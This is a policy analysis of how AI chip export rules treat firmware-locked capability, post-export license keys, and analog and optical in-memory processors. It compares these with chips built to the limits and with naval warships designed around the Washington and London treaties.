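BIS's 2022 rule covered chips that "have or are programmable to have" a transfer rate of 600 GB/s, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022). Nvidia's assurance about the A800 followed that wording closely. A spokesperson said the A800's hardware ensured it always met the test and that it "cannot be programmed to exceed it", according to AI Business' *Nvidia Offers Slower AI Chip to China Amid US Export Ban*.

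The assurance suggests something stronger than a driver setting, but it doesn't specify the mechanism or who couldn't do the programming. Even if customers cannot change the limit, Nvidia may be able to lift it with new firmware, and a strict reader could call such a chip programmable.

Nvidia probably reduced the link speeds of the A800 and H800 by turning off whole NVLink connections instead of slowing each one. The A100 has 12 connections of 50 GB/s each, and eight of them would provide the A800's 400 GB/s. Eight of the H100's 18 connections would likewise provide the H800's 400 GB/s. These totals don't show whether Nvidia used fuses or firmware. Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia creates pared back H100 GPU for export to China, called H800* reports that Nvidia declined to disclose the exact differences between the H800 and the H100.

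Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance* reports that 78 of the 144 processing blocks on the H20's die are active, compared with 132 on the fastest H100. At the H100's rate per block, 78 blocks would have a TPP of about 9,360 (15,832 × 78 ÷ 132), but the H20's is 2,368. Nvidia must therefore also have cut the rate of matrix arithmetic in each active block to about a quarter of the H100's.

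If firmware alone imposed that second cut, anyone who bypassed it could nearly quadruple the chip's TPP. If Nvidia used fuses, the gain would be much harder to get. The block count and the rating are consistent with either method.

Nvidia reduced the AI performance of its two gaming cards for China, the RTX 4090D and 5090D, in different ways. According to Nvidia's published specifications, the 4090D has 11% fewer cores than the 4090 and 11% less AI performance, so the missing cores account for the whole reduction. The 5090D has as many cores as the 5090 but 29% less AI performance. Nvidia therefore restricted the 5090D's matrix arithmetic while leaving its cores on, but the specifications don't show how.

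### The limit on cryptocurrency mining

The best-documented failure of a software limit involves gaming cards. In early 2021, miners of the cryptocurrency Ethereum were buying graphics cards in bulk, and gamers could not find any. In response, Nvidia announced in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021) that the driver for its new RTX 3060 would detect Ethereum mining and cut mining speed by around 50%, and that it would sell miners a separate line of cards.

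Nvidia told PC Gamer, in *Nvidia says its cryptocurrency mining limiter 'cannot be hacked'*, that users could not remove the limit because of a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware. Smith and Cutress (2021), in *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware*, doubted on the day of the announcement that the limit would last very long. They pointed out that miners had a strong financial motive to break it and that a single breach would work on every RTX 3060 sold from then on.

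| Date | Event | Share of full mining speed available |
|---|---|---|
| 25 February 2021 | Nvidia launches the RTX 3060 | About 50% |
| March 2021 | Nvidia releases a driver without the full limit | 100% in some configurations |
| August 2021 | The mining company NiceHash announces a partial unlock | 70% |
| 7 May 2022 | NiceHash announces a full unlock of most limited cards | 100% |
| Later in May 2022 | NiceHash unlocks the two remaining models | 90% |

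Nvidia itself was the first to breach the RTX 3060's mining limit, less than three weeks after the card went on sale, when it gave developers a test driver that, in its words, "inadvertently included code used for internal development". Notebookcheck reports that the card's mining rate rose from 25 million calculations per second to between 45 and 50 million. According to Tyson (2021), in *Nvidia GeForce 470.05 driver kills RTX 3060 hash rate limiter*, some earlier reports of a breach were false because the miners were producing a different currency that Nvidia had not restricted.

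Nvidia withdrew the driver, but copies were already circulating. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*, explains that the cards accepted the driver because Nvidia had signed it, and that it had no expiry date. The damage was limited because the driver ran only on Windows, while large mining companies mostly used Linux, and because some of the other checks still worked. Smith estimated the profit from an unrestricted card at about $5 a day, enough to repay its $329 list price in 66 days.

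Nvidia revised the limit and extended it to most of its other gaming cards. The later breaches came from outside the company. TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards* reports the 70% and 100% figures and says that a Polish testing site confirmed the full unlock. The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround* (2022) dates the announcement to May, and Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB* covers the last two models. Nvidia reportedly removed the limit from its drivers later in 2022, after Ethereum ended mining.

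The limit partly held for about 14 months against commercial opponents. That is a poor record for a limit meant to restrain a state, since AI chips stay useful for years. But the comparison with limits on AI chips is somewhat unfair, because Nvidia had to recognise one kind of program among many and slow only that one, which is harder than capping a chip's speed for every program. A cap set by fuses would also not depend on every future driver being free of mistakes.

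### Whether TPP includes disabled circuits

BIS deleted the test for programmable chips in October 2023, along with the transfer-rate criterion, and put nothing similar in the new definition. The rule's text (Justia, 2023) supports two readings of how TPP treats circuits that a maker has switched off.

BIS doesn't mention disabled processing units in its notes on calculating the rate. A regulator who wanted to include them could cite the instruction to calculate the rate "at its maximum value theoretically possible" and to add up all processing units "on the integrated circuit", since a disabled unit is still physically on the chip. The manufacturer could reply that a unit that cannot run has a theoretical peak of zero. It could also cite the next sentence of the notes, in which BIS assumes that the rate is the highest one the manufacturer claims in its literature.

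In practice, BIS seems to accept the maker's reading. With all 144 blocks running at the H100's rate, the H20's die would have a TPP of about 17,270, far above the 4,800 threshold. Yet the chip fell outside 3A090, so the US government had to send Nvidia a special notice to stop H20 exports in April 2025. This precedent is weaker for a chip limited only by firmware, since BIS has not said publicly whether the permanence of a limit matters.

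Disabled blocks also help a chip pass the density test, because BIS still counts their area. If BIS excluded area in proportion to the disabled blocks, the H20's counted area would fall from 814 to about 441 square millimetres and its density would rise from 2.9 to 5.4, which is high enough for BIS to control the chip.

### Keys that enable hardware after export

Sellers can also raise a chip's capability after export by sending the customer a software key. In November 2024, § 734.19 of the export rules covered only passwords and similar information that gives access to controlled software or technology. Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) added software keys, effective 2 December.

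Barnes & Thornburg's *U.S. Export Controls on Software License Keys* explains that a key now falls under the same controls as the software or hardware it unlocks. BIS classifies a hardware key in the matching software entry, so a key to equipment in entry 5A992 belongs in 5D992. The controls also cover keys that renew an existing licence, so a company that sold a product without needing permission may need it to renew the key if the US has since put the customer on a list of restricted parties.

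Suppose a company exports a data-centre chip with a TPP of 2,300 and a die of 800 square millimetres. Its density is 2.9, so it needs no licence under 3A090. The company later offers a key that doubles the chip's speed, which raises its TPP to 4,600 and its density to 5.75 and puts it in 3A090.b. BIS would presumably classify the key by the chip it creates. The seller might argue that the key should be classified by the uncontrolled chip the customer already has, but that would let companies export a controlled chip in two uncontrolled steps.

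The provision regulates key suppliers under US jurisdiction. It does little about buyers who defeat the lock, and it provides no way to recall a leaked key.

### The case for counting latent capability

A regulator could avoid relying on locks by counting latent capability, meaning everything the chip could do if all its working circuits were enabled. Under a rule that counts only enabled capability, a chip could pass when it is sold, but a single breach years later could unlock every chip of that model, and the regulator could not get them back.

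The independent laboratory tests that BIS introduced in 2026 would not help, because a test of a locked chip measures only its locked speed. An inspector who opens the chip may see the spare circuits but usually cannot tell what it would take to enable them.

Firmware limits are less reliable under a treaty than under export controls. Nvidia has commercial and legal reasons to keep the chips it sells to China restricted, but a state that makes its own chips can write and approve firmware that removes the restriction, so the limit depends on the state keeping its word. Negotiators face the same difficulty with missiles whose range is limited by software.

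The main objection is that latent counting would subject ordinary products to controls. Makers sell the same die at several grades by disabling some of its circuits, and some of those circuits are defective and will never work. Even the H100 has 12 of its 144 blocks switched off, so counting them would raise its TPP by 9% without making it more capable. A cheap graphics card made from a partly defective die would get the same rating as the best card in the range. AMD publishes an official performance rating for each series of its Epyc server processors (current edition: AMD, 2026), and ratings like these would have to include circuits that customers cannot use.

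In its comments on the 2023 controls, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2024) had already asked for a narrower rule. It proposed exempting chips that shops sell to the general public without restriction, arguing that the way they are sold makes effective control impossible. Latent counting would instead broaden the rule.

A better rule would distinguish limits by how hard they are to reverse. BIS could ignore circuits that are missing, defective or permanently disabled by fuses, and count any that firmware, a driver or a key could enable. Its 2022 test for programmable chips took roughly this approach to link speed. Makers would have to disclose how they impose each limit, which Nvidia has been reluctant to do. They could still sell several grades of the same die if they made the differences permanent.

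### Making locks trustworthy

If regulators want to accept reversible limits, they need locks that users can't bypass and a way to check them. Most of the basic tools already exist. A chip can refuse firmware that lacks the maker's digital signature, and it can send a signed report of the firmware it is running (attestation). A tamper-evident enclosure shows whether someone has opened the hardware, and some designs also erase the chip's secret keys if someone does. Ansari describes both signature checks and attestation on Nvidia's H100, based on keys that Nvidia fuses into the chip during manufacture.

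Signatures are not enough, since the faulty driver in the mining case had a valid one. Attestation would have revealed which cards were running it if owners had been required to report. An expiring licence would have been more effective. Ansari describes a RAND proposal under which a chip falls back to 1% of its performance unless its owner obtains a new licence. Because § 734.19 covers renewals, such a licence could also give BIS some control over a chip long after its export.

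Ansari reviews 20 mechanisms for governing AI hardware and rates how close each is to use. A "near-term" mechanism needs engineering but no basic research, while one that "requires R&D" is plausible but has no working prototype.

| Mechanism | Rating |
|---|---|
| Licences built on existing commercial chip security | Near-term |
| Licences that can resist a hostile state | Requires R&D |
| Counting a chip's operations in hardware | Requires R&D |
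| Off-switches built into the chip | Requires R&D |
| A secure processor in a tamper-proof enclosure | Requires R&D |
| Limits on links outside an approved group of chips | Speculative |
| Approval of training runs by several governments' keys | Speculative |

The circuits for an off-switch can be small. One design spreads 10,000 security blocks across a chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors, for a total of at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. It is harder to protect the chip from an owner with a laboratory and a government's budget. Researchers have repeatedly found flaws in Intel's secure processing technology, SGX, despite its years of commercial development. Ansari therefore argues for a standard closer to nuclear inspection, in which tampering leaves evidence, rather than requiring unbreakable protection.

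The Semiconductor Industry Association opposed such mechanisms when BIS asked about them in 2023. It warned that foreign customers would avoid US chips for fear of surveillance. That concern is serious, especially if one government can disable another country's computers. The association also doubted that anyone could track the more than one trillion semiconductors shipped each year, but this objection is weak because only a tiny fraction of them are advanced AI chips.

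Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop secure mechanisms, and that the new chips would take another four years to become widespread. Until then, regulators who accept a reversible limit are relying mostly on the manufacturer's assurances and on software similar to what failed to stop the miners.

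## In-memory, analog and optical computing

Some chips multiply matrices inside their memory, with electric currents or with light, instead of in ordinary arithmetic circuits. BIS names in-memory processors among the chips that 3A090 covers. But the TPP formula uses an operation count and a bit length, and neither is obvious for a current or a beam of light. A maker and a regulator can therefore reach very different scores for the same chip. This ambiguity has had little practical effect so far, because the analog chips with published results are far too small to run a large model.

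### How a grid of memory cells multiplies

An ordinary chip spends much of its time and energy moving a model's weights from memory to its arithmetic circuits. An analog in-memory chip leaves the weights in memory, where each cell stores one as a conductance, or how easily current passes through the cell. The chip applies the inputs as voltages along the rows of a grid of cells and measures the current that comes out of each column.

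By Ohm's law, the current through a cell equals the voltage times the conductance, so each cell performs a multiplication. By Kirchhoff's current law, currents that flow into the same wire add up, so each column performs an addition. Suppose the two inputs are 0.2 and 0.1 volts:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1, 0.2 volts | 10 microsiemens → 2 microamps | 20 microsiemens → 4 microamps |
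| Row 2, 0.1 volts | 30 microsiemens → 3 microamps | 5 microsiemens → 0.5 microamps |
| Total current | 5 microamps | 4.5 microamps |

The grid multiplies a vector by a two-by-two matrix in a single step, which takes four multiply-accumulates. A bigger grid does more of them in the same step. *3D-NAND-CIM* (Narayanan, Vasilopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes a test chip from IBM and the memory maker Micron. Each grid on the chip has 512 by 256 weights and performs 131,072 multiply-accumulates at once. The cells are flash memory, the kind used in solid-state drives.

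A conductance can't be negative, so the chip uses four cells for each weight, at the crossings of two rows and two columns. Positive inputs go to one row and negative inputs to the other, and the chip subtracts one column's current from the other's.

### Converters, noise and drift

The rest of the computer is digital, so an analog chip has to turn numbers into voltages and currents back into numbers. The IBM and Micron chip applies each 8-bit input as a series of pulses, from the most significant bit to the least. A converter on each column then counts how often the current fills a small capacitor. The memory cells that do the multiplication take up only about 0.25 square millimetres of silicon, while their converters, input drivers and control circuits take up about 5.

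Converters also lose precision. An exact sum of 512 products of 8-bit inputs and 4-bit weights can need 21 bits, and a converter with that resolution would be large and slow. Other errors come from resistance in the wires and from cells whose conductance differs from the intended value. Any charge left in a capacitor at the end of a pulse is lost unless the chip carries it over to the next pulse. Narayanan and colleagues found that carrying it over reduced the error markedly.

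Engineers express the total error as a number of effective bits, by asking how coarsely a digital chip would have to round to do as badly:

effective bits = log₂(range of outputs ÷ (√12 × typical error))

On the IBM and Micron chip, outputs run from −1 to 1 and the typical error is 0.041, which gives about 3.8 bits. The researchers instead compared the chip with digital arithmetic. When they set each cell to one of 16 levels, nominally 4 bits, the results were about as accurate as digital results with 8-bit inputs and 3-bit weights.

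Some cells also change after the chip writes them. IBM's earlier analog chips used phase-change memory, which stores a weight in a material that can be partly glassy and partly crystalline. The material's conductance drifts down over time. If conductance is proportional to time raised to the power −0.05, a cell keeps 57% of its one-second value after a day. A chip can correct for a uniform fall by scaling up its outputs, but cells drift at different rates. *Analogue Phase Change Computational Memory with High Precision Reads* (2026) describes a cell with a conductive liner that makes readings more precise.

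### Digital and optical designs

A digital in-memory processor avoids these errors by placing ordinary logic gates among the memory cells. TPP applies to it without difficulty. Narayanan and colleagues compare their chip with a digital circuit from 2026 that performs 1.58 trillion 8-bit operations per second in 0.932 square millimetres. The digital circuit has a TPP of 12.6 and a performance density of 13.6, more than twice the strictest limit in 3A090. A chip made of enough copies to reach a TPP of 4,800 would take up about 354 square millimetres. It would hold only about 50 million weights, so it would have to reload its memory constantly to run a language model.

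Optical processors represent numbers by the brightness or phase of light. If a beam at 50% brightness passes through a filter that transmits 40% of the light, it comes out at 20%, so the filter multiplies 0.5 by 0.4. A detector that receives several beams adds them. Designs that use interference, in which light waves reinforce or cancel each other, can also handle negative numbers. The US company Lightmatter and researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing have built optical processors. Light crosses a chip in a fraction of a nanosecond, but the processor still needs converters at each end, and optical components are much larger than transistors.

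### What the export rules cover

BIS's October 2022 rule had a separate paragraph for analog chips. BIS multiplied their operations per second by a fixed 8, whatever their precision, and added the result to the score of any digital circuits on the same chip. BIS's examples included memristors (cells with adjustable resistance), photonics and analog memory.

The 2022 rule also set out how to count operations for these chips. A unit performed 2N − 1 operations each time it updated an output based on N inputs, and every adjustable weight counted as an input. If a regulator treated a column with four inputs and four weights as one unit, N would be 8 and the column would be counted as performing 15 operations, although it performs only seven (four multiplications and three additions). The formula could therefore roughly double a chip's score, but chips with transfer rates below 600 GB/s were exempt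 regardless of their score.

BIS deleted all of this in October 2023, when it adopted TPP. The entry now covers chips "having one or more digital processing units" that reach the TPP and density limits. It still lists in-memory processors but not photonics or analog memory.

A chipmaker could argue that a grid of analog cells isn't a digital processing unit, so only the chip's digital circuits count toward its TPP. BIS could reply that nearly every analog chip has a digital controller, which brings the chip under the entry, and that TPP is the total for all processing units, not just digital ones. BIS also wrote in 2023 that the new paragraphs expanded the scope of control, which suggests it didn't mean to release analog chips. BIS has the better argument, but the text is ambiguous.

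Two other entries help a little. Entry 4A090 covers both analog and digital computers, but only if they contain a chip that meets the 3A090.a limits. Entry 4A004 covers "optical computers" and "neural computers" of any speed. An optical computer must have logic elements "based on directly coupled optical devices", so a maker could argue that a design that converts light to electricity between steps doesn't qualify. A neural computer's hardware can adjust its own connections in response to earlier data. That might cover an analog chip that learns, but probably not one that only runs a trained model.

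The memory limit that BIS introduced in January 2026 would miss these chips almost entirely, because it counts only bandwidth to dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), the type used in high-bandwidth memory stacks. A chip that multiplies weights inside flash memory doesn't have to read them from DRAM.

### Scoring an analog chip

The IBM and Micron chip has four grids and takes 360 nanoseconds to complete a multiplication, so its peak rate is:

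4 × 131,072 × 2 ÷ 360 nanoseconds = 2.9 trillion operations per second

That peak depends partly on how much error is tolerated. When Narayanan and colleagues shortened the measurement, the chip ran faster and its error grew gradually. A digital chip that runs too fast starts giving wrong answers, which sets a fairly clear maximum, but an analog chip has no such limit. BIS uses the highest rate the manufacturer claims, which the manufacturer could raise or lower by choosing how much error to tolerate. A regulator also shouldn't count every cell, because the memory has at least 48 working layers and the chip uses one at a time. Counting them all would inflate the rate at least 48-fold.

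The prototype is too small for its bit length to affect its legal status. But if a company put 160 copies of it on one chip, the circuits would cover about 800 square millimetres, hold roughly 4 billion weights and perform 467 trillion operations per second. All of that area would count, because IBM made the logic die on a 14-nanometre process with non-planar transistors.

| Reading | TPP of the prototype | TPP of 160 copies | Density | Status of 160 copies |
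|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analog grids don't count | 0 | 0 | 0 | Not controlled |
| 4 bits, roughly the effective precision | 12 | 1,869 | 2.3 | Not controlled |
| 8 bits, the longer input | 23 | 3,738 | 4.7 | Controlled under 3A090.b |

The 8-bit reading fits the text best, since BIS uses the longer of the two inputs to the multiplication. A chipmaker might object that the cells receive a series of pulses rather than an 8-bit number. That argument could backfire, because BIS might then count each pulse as a separate operation. The argument for 4 bits is that nobody can get 8-bit results from the chip, so scoring it like an 8-bit digital processor overstates what it can do.

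The maker could also escape the density limits by moving the logic to an older process with planar transistors, leaving only the TPP limit of 4,800. The Bureau of Industry and Security would presumably exclude the flash cells from the chip area it counts, as it does high-bandwidth memory, even though those cells do the multiplying. But older processes make this gap hard to use. A 40-nanometre flash chip from 2022 performs 16.6 trillion operations per second in 190 square millimetres, giving it a TPP of 133 at 8 bits. It would take about 36 of these chips to reach 4,800.

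Optical devices can get absurdly high scores. A lens can turn an image into its Fourier transform, a pattern in which every output point depends on every input point. For an image of a million points, calculating this directly would take a trillion multiply-accumulates. A lens that processed 1,000 images per second would therefore have a TPP of 16,000 at 8 bits, slightly more than an H100. But a digital chip can use the fast Fourier transform to get the same result with only about 10 million multiplications per image, and the lens can't do any other calculation.

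BIS could end most of the uncertainty by restoring a fixed bit length for analog units and counting only weights that the user can change. A fixed length of 8 bits would give chips with 3-bit accuracy a higher score than their accuracy justifies, but makers would know the score in advance.

### What the chips have done

The table uses figures that Narayanan and colleagues collected. Accuracy loss is how many percentage points less accurate a model is on the chip than in an ordinary digital version.

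| Chip | Memory | Weights, millions | Trillion operations per second | TPP at 8 bits | Accuracy loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, 2023 | Phase-change | 8.5 | 69.6 | 557 | 0.9 (speech recognition) |
| IBM, 2023 | Phase-change | 4 | 63.1 | 505 | 0.86 (small images) |
| 40-nanometre chip, 2022 | Flash | 76 | 16.6 | 133 | Not specified |
| 65-nanometre chip, 2025 | Resistive | 0.06 | 0.23 | 2 | 1.6 (handwritten digits) |
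| IBM and Micron, 2026 | Flash | 24 | 2.9 | 23 | 0.43 (small images) |

None of them reaches a TPP of 1,600, the lowest threshold in 3A090. But a version of the second IBM chip that was four times as large would have a TPP of about 2,020 and a density of 12.4, so BIS would control it under the 8-bit reading.

The accuracy results are good, but they come from easy tasks. On a harder set of small images, with 100 categories instead of ten, the IBM and Micron chip scored 76.6%, compared with 79.8% for the digital version. The chip did only the multiplications by stored weights, and ordinary software did everything else.

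Commercial products are also small. *TetraMem 12nm analog chip* (Peddie, 2026) reports that the US company TetraMem has sent its MLX300 design to the factory. The chip stores up to 64 million 4-bit weights in resistive memory and is intended for audio, vision and small language models. A model with 8 billion weights would need 125 of these chips.

EnCharge, another US company, is closer to the export threshold. Peddie (2026) reports in *EnCharge brings analog compute to M.2* that its EN100 targets 200 trillion operations per second at 8.25 watts. The TPP is exactly 1,600 if that speed is for 8-bit numbers, or 800 if it is for 4-bit numbers. The TPP may not matter, because M.2 is a slot for small cards, mainly in laptops and desktop computers, and BIS exempts chips with a TPP below 4,800 that aren't designed or marketed for data centres.

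*CHIPSMORE* (2026) describes chiplets that compute inside their memory and interconnect to speed up language models serving several requests.

### Claims of a thousandfold speed-up

In October 2025, news reports said that a chip from Peking University could be 1,000 times as fast as Nvidia's H100. The chip solves matrix equations, which is a different task from multiplying by a matrix. In the grid above, voltages of 0.2 and 0.1 produced currents of 5 and 4.5 microamps. A solver instead receives the currents, and its amplifiers adjust the voltages until the circuit settles at 0.2 and 0.1.

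A single analog pass gives only an approximate answer. *Precise and scalable analogue matrix equation solving using resistive random-access memory chips* (Zuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to improve it by repeatedly correcting the error. For the equation 3x = 1, with 0.3 as a rough inverse of 3, the first answer is 0.3. Multiplying it by 3 gives 0.9, which leaves an error of 0.1. Multiplying that error by 0.3 gives a correction of 0.03, so the second answer is 0.33, and the third is 0.333. With cells that store only 3 bits each, the researchers solved equations with 16-by-16 matrices to a precision of 24 bits.

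That is an impressive answer to the precision problem, but the speed claim is much narrower than the headlines suggest. A press report on Peking University's website says the chip could be 1,000 times as fast "with future improvements". TMTPost (2025) gives a range of 100 to 1,000 times for tasks such as separating the signals that reach a mobile base station with many antennas. Those tasks involve solving equations, whereas language models spend most of their time multiplying matrices.

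The start-up Anatrix has since turned the research into a product, the AX100. Global Times' *Chinese firm unveils world's first fully integrated analog chip* (2026) reports that the chip solved a matrix equation in under 100 nanoseconds. The company also tested it on AI training, where it cut the computation needed to update two models by 92% and 56%. Those models had only 2.93 million and 2.72 million parameters, according to RFID世界网's *首颗全集成模拟计算芯片流片* (2026). DeepSeek-V3 has almost 250,000 times as many parameters as the smaller model. On the base-station task, the company estimated throughput at 20 to 207 times that of digital chips, well short of 1,000 times.

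The TPP of an analog equation solver is unclear. A digital chip needs about n³/3 multiply-accumulates to solve an equation with an n-by-n matrix, or about 700,000 for a 128-by-128 matrix. An analog circuit that settled in 100 nanoseconds would therefore match a digital chip doing 7 trillion multiply-accumulates per second, which at 8 bits is a TPP of about 112. But the circuit performs no individual multiply-accumulates, so its maker could argue that its TPP is zero.

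Chik (2026) reports in *Chinese team's brain-mimicking chip 'up to 478 times faster than Nvidia GPU'* that Peking University researchers also worked on a chip that models brain structures "up to 478 times faster" than Nvidia's A100. This result, too, is for one specialised task.

### How close this is to large models

The density of flash memory gives optimists a strong new argument. The IBM and Micron chip stores 4.8 million weights per square millimetre, more than 70 times as many as either of IBM's phase-change chips. At that density, a model with 70 billion parameters would need about 14,000 square millimetres of logic, or 17 dies the size of an H100's. With phase-change memory, it would need over a million square millimetres.

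The approach also appeals to companies that mainly want to generate text because it could be fast. The imaginary chip with 160 copies could use each of its 4 billion weights once in about 17 microseconds, while an H20 would take around 500 microseconds just to read that many 4-bit weights from memory. The 17-microsecond figure is a best case, since it leaves out attention and assumes that every grid is always busy. Anatrix says that older factories can make its chip, which would matter to Chinese companies without access to the most advanced manufacturing processes.

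Sceptics can point to energy efficiency, which was supposed to be the main advantage. The flash prototype performs 4.2 trillion operations per second per watt. Nvidia's B200 performs 9 trillion per second per watt at 4 bits, based on a rated power of about 1,000 watts for the whole chip. Narayanan and colleagues expect large improvements once they remove test circuits and simplify the converters. But digital chips are improving too, and their move to 4-bit arithmetic has reduced the advantage analog chips had from low precision.

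Noise is a more serious concern, because errors can build up over the dozens of layers in a large model. Developers usually train a model to tolerate the hardware's noise, which is expensive for a model with hundreds of billions of parameters. *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators* (2026) is an attempt to avoid that step. The key-value cache is another obstacle because it changes with every token and flash is slow to rewrite. Narayanan and colleagues suggest using analog chips for the layers with fixed weights and leaving ordinary memory free for the cache.

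It therefore seems possible for an analog chip to serve a large model alongside digital chips, but nobody has shown one working at close to the necessary scale. For a party under a TPP limit today, buying H20s or adding memory bandwidth is a far better option.

Training is further away because it changes a model's weights at every step. To change the weights in the IBM and Micron chip, an operator has to erase a whole block of flash and then program the cells one at a time.

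## Weapons designed to treaty definitions

States have designed weapons around the wording of treaties since at least 1919. The naval treaties between the world wars offer the best evidence, because historians now know what many of the ships really weighed and can distinguish clever design from false declarations, though several ships involved both.

### Cruisers at the 10,000-ton limit

A ship's displacement is the weight of the water it pushes aside, which equals the ship's own weight. The Washington Naval Treaty, reproduced in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), used displacement as its main metric. It capped the total tonnage of capital ships, such as battleships, for the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy. It classed a new warship as a capital ship if it displaced more than 10,000 tons or carried a gun with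 a bore above 8 inches. Aircraft carriers had separate totals. A navy could build any number of ships below both thresholds.

The negotiators had also tried to cap the number of smaller ships. *The Washington Naval Treaty* (2018), an article on the naval-history blog Naval Gazing, explains that Britain believed it needed 70 cruisers to police its empire, far more than the United States or Japan would accept. The parties settled for limiting the size of each ship, and based the limit on Britain's existing Hawkins class.

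Navies soon built cruisers to that limit as standard. Pen & Sword's *Warships After London* (2020) describes a competition in "treaty cruisers", which had the maximum displacement and several 8-inch guns. Building up to the limit was lawful, as it was for Nvidia's H20. The first American treaty cruisers, the Pensacola class, carried ten 8-inch guns on 9,100 tons. Japan's Myōkō class carried ten guns of almost the same size but displaced 11,633 tons, 16% over the limit.

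The parties' next successful conference produced the London Naval Treaty of 1930, reproduced in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*. The treaty limited the United States to 18 cruisers with guns above 6.1 inches, Britain to 15 and Japan to 12. It also set total tonnages for those ships and for cruisers with smaller guns. France and Italy stayed out of this part of the treaty.

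### Fuel outside the definition

Negotiators in 1922 also had to decide what to include in a ship's weight. They chose "standard displacement", which covered the crew, ammunition, food and stores but left out fuel and reserve water for the boilers. According to Naval Gazing, the American delegates argued that counting fuel would penalise a navy that had to cross the Pacific. An Italian ship built for the Mediterranean could use the same weight for guns and armour.

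A designer could therefore add fuel without using up any of the limit. Japan's small carrier Ryūjō carried 2,490 tons of fuel, equal to almost a third of its declared displacement. But the larger hull and tanks needed to hold it still counted, so a long-range ship remained at some disadvantage.

The treaty also counted only stores "intended to be carried in war", so a navy could leave some out by saying it didn't intend to carry them. In comments below the Naval Gazing article, a reader says the US Navy reclassified half the ammunition space in one class of cruiser as an emergency reserve. The blog's author adds that navies kept parts of their torpedo protection dry so that they didn't have to count the liquid. Neither cites documents for these claims.

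Politicians noticed the ambiguity at the time. Hansard (1931), the record of the British Parliament, reports that Commander Bellairs asked whether every party was counting its full war equipment, and the Admiralty replied that it had no reason to suppose otherwise. Bellairs also asked how many days of food and water the figures included, which the treaty didn't specify. The parties exchanged declared weights and dimensions but had no right to board each other's ships to check them.

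The United States openly stretched a different clause. The treaty let each country convert two unfinished capital ships into carriers of up to 33,000 tons, but American designers couldn't make effective carriers at that weight. The government relied on a provision that allowed up to 3,000 tons of extra protection against air and submarine attack when a navy rebuilt an existing ship. Naval Gazing writes that the Lexington and Saratoga displaced 36,000 tons but were listed at 33,000, with an asterisk. This reading was doubtful because the provision dealt with ships a navy had retained, but the other parties could see what the Americans were claiming.

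### Ryūjō and the definition of a carrier

The 1922 treaty limited Japan to 81,000 tons of aircraft carriers, but it defined a carrier as a ship of more than 10,000 tons, so smaller ones did not count toward the limit. Japan planned Ryūjō at about 7,900 tons to take advantage of this exclusion.

History of War's *Ryujo (aircraft carrier)* says the small original design held 24 aircraft. The navy decided this was too few and added a second hangar on top of the first without enlarging the hull. That doubled the capacity to 48 aircraft, but the ship could operate only 37 of them.

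Japan laid Ryūjō's keel in November 1929. Less than five months later, Japan signed the London treaty, which redefined a carrier as any surface warship built exclusively to carry aircraft, "whatever its displacement". Ryūjō, still more than three years from entering service, would now count as a carrier.

Navypedia puts Ryūjō's real displacement at nearly 10,000 metric tons, about 25% above the declared figure. The 1922 definition would not have covered the ship even at that weight, so the false declaration is harder to explain than the design. Under the 1930 definition, though, Japan could use every undeclared ton for another carrier.

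The extra hangar gave the ship poor stability. After another top-heavy Japanese warship capsized in 1934, the navy gave Ryūjō ballast and hull bulges and removed four of its guns. A typhoon damaged it the following year. By 1936 its standard displacement was about 10,400 tons, so the repairs alone would have pushed it over the old threshold.

The new definition also had a weakness, the word "exclusive". The 1930 treaty allowed a cruiser to have a landing deck without counting as a carrier, although such ships could make up no more than a quarter of a country's cruiser tonnage. The 1936 London treaty, reproduced in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, defined carriers as ships "designed or adapted primarily" to operate aircraft. This test of purpose resembles BIS's test of whether a maker designed or marketed a chip for data centres. Japan, which didn't sign the 1936 treaty,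 was by then building seaplane tenders that it could easily convert into carriers, and it later converted two.

### The Mogami class and its replaceable guns

By 1930 Japan had, or was building, all 12 of the heavy cruisers it was allowed. It had tonnage left for cruisers with guns of up to 6.1 inches, so it gave each of its four new Mogami-class ships 15 guns of exactly that size. The designers also made it possible to replace the turrets with ones for 8-inch guns.

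From 1939, Japan replaced the guns on each ship with ten 8-inch guns. A shell's weight rises roughly with the cube of its diameter, so each new shell weighed about 2.2 times as much as an old one. Even with a third fewer guns, a full salvo was about 50% heavier.

Changing the guns broke no treaty, because the London limits had expired at the end of 1936 and Japan had left the talks on a replacement. Until then the cruisers carried the permitted guns. Their capacity for larger guns was latent, like the extra speed of a chip that firmware holds below a threshold, although replacing turrets takes far more work than changing firmware.

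Japan did lie about the ships' weight. It declared 8,500 tons when the design weight was 9,500, and the finished ships displaced about 11,000. In 1935 the Royal Navy's director of naval construction said the Japanese must be "building their ships out of cardboard or lying". The designers had also saved weight with aluminium and welding, but gunnery trials cracked the welds. The Japanese navy had to add bulges for stability, which slowed the ships by two knots.

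The 1936 treaty would have made it harder to surprise other navies with such a conversion, because parties had to give four months' notice before altering a ship in a way that moved it into another category.

### The Deutschland class

Article 190 of the Treaty of Versailles, reproduced in Mazal Library's *Nuernberg Military Tribunal*, limited Germany's replacement armoured ships to 10,000 tons. It did not limit the size of their guns, although an Allied commission had authority over the armament of new ships. The Allies assumed that a ship of that weight could only be a slow coastal defence vessel.

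German designers instead produced a long-range raider with six 11-inch guns. They welded over 90% of the hull, which made it 15% lighter than a riveted one. Diesel engines saved more weight and gave the first ship a range of 10,000 nautical miles at 20 knots. The raider outgunned the 8-inch cruisers of the Washington powers and was faster than most battleships. The British called the three ships "pocket battleships".

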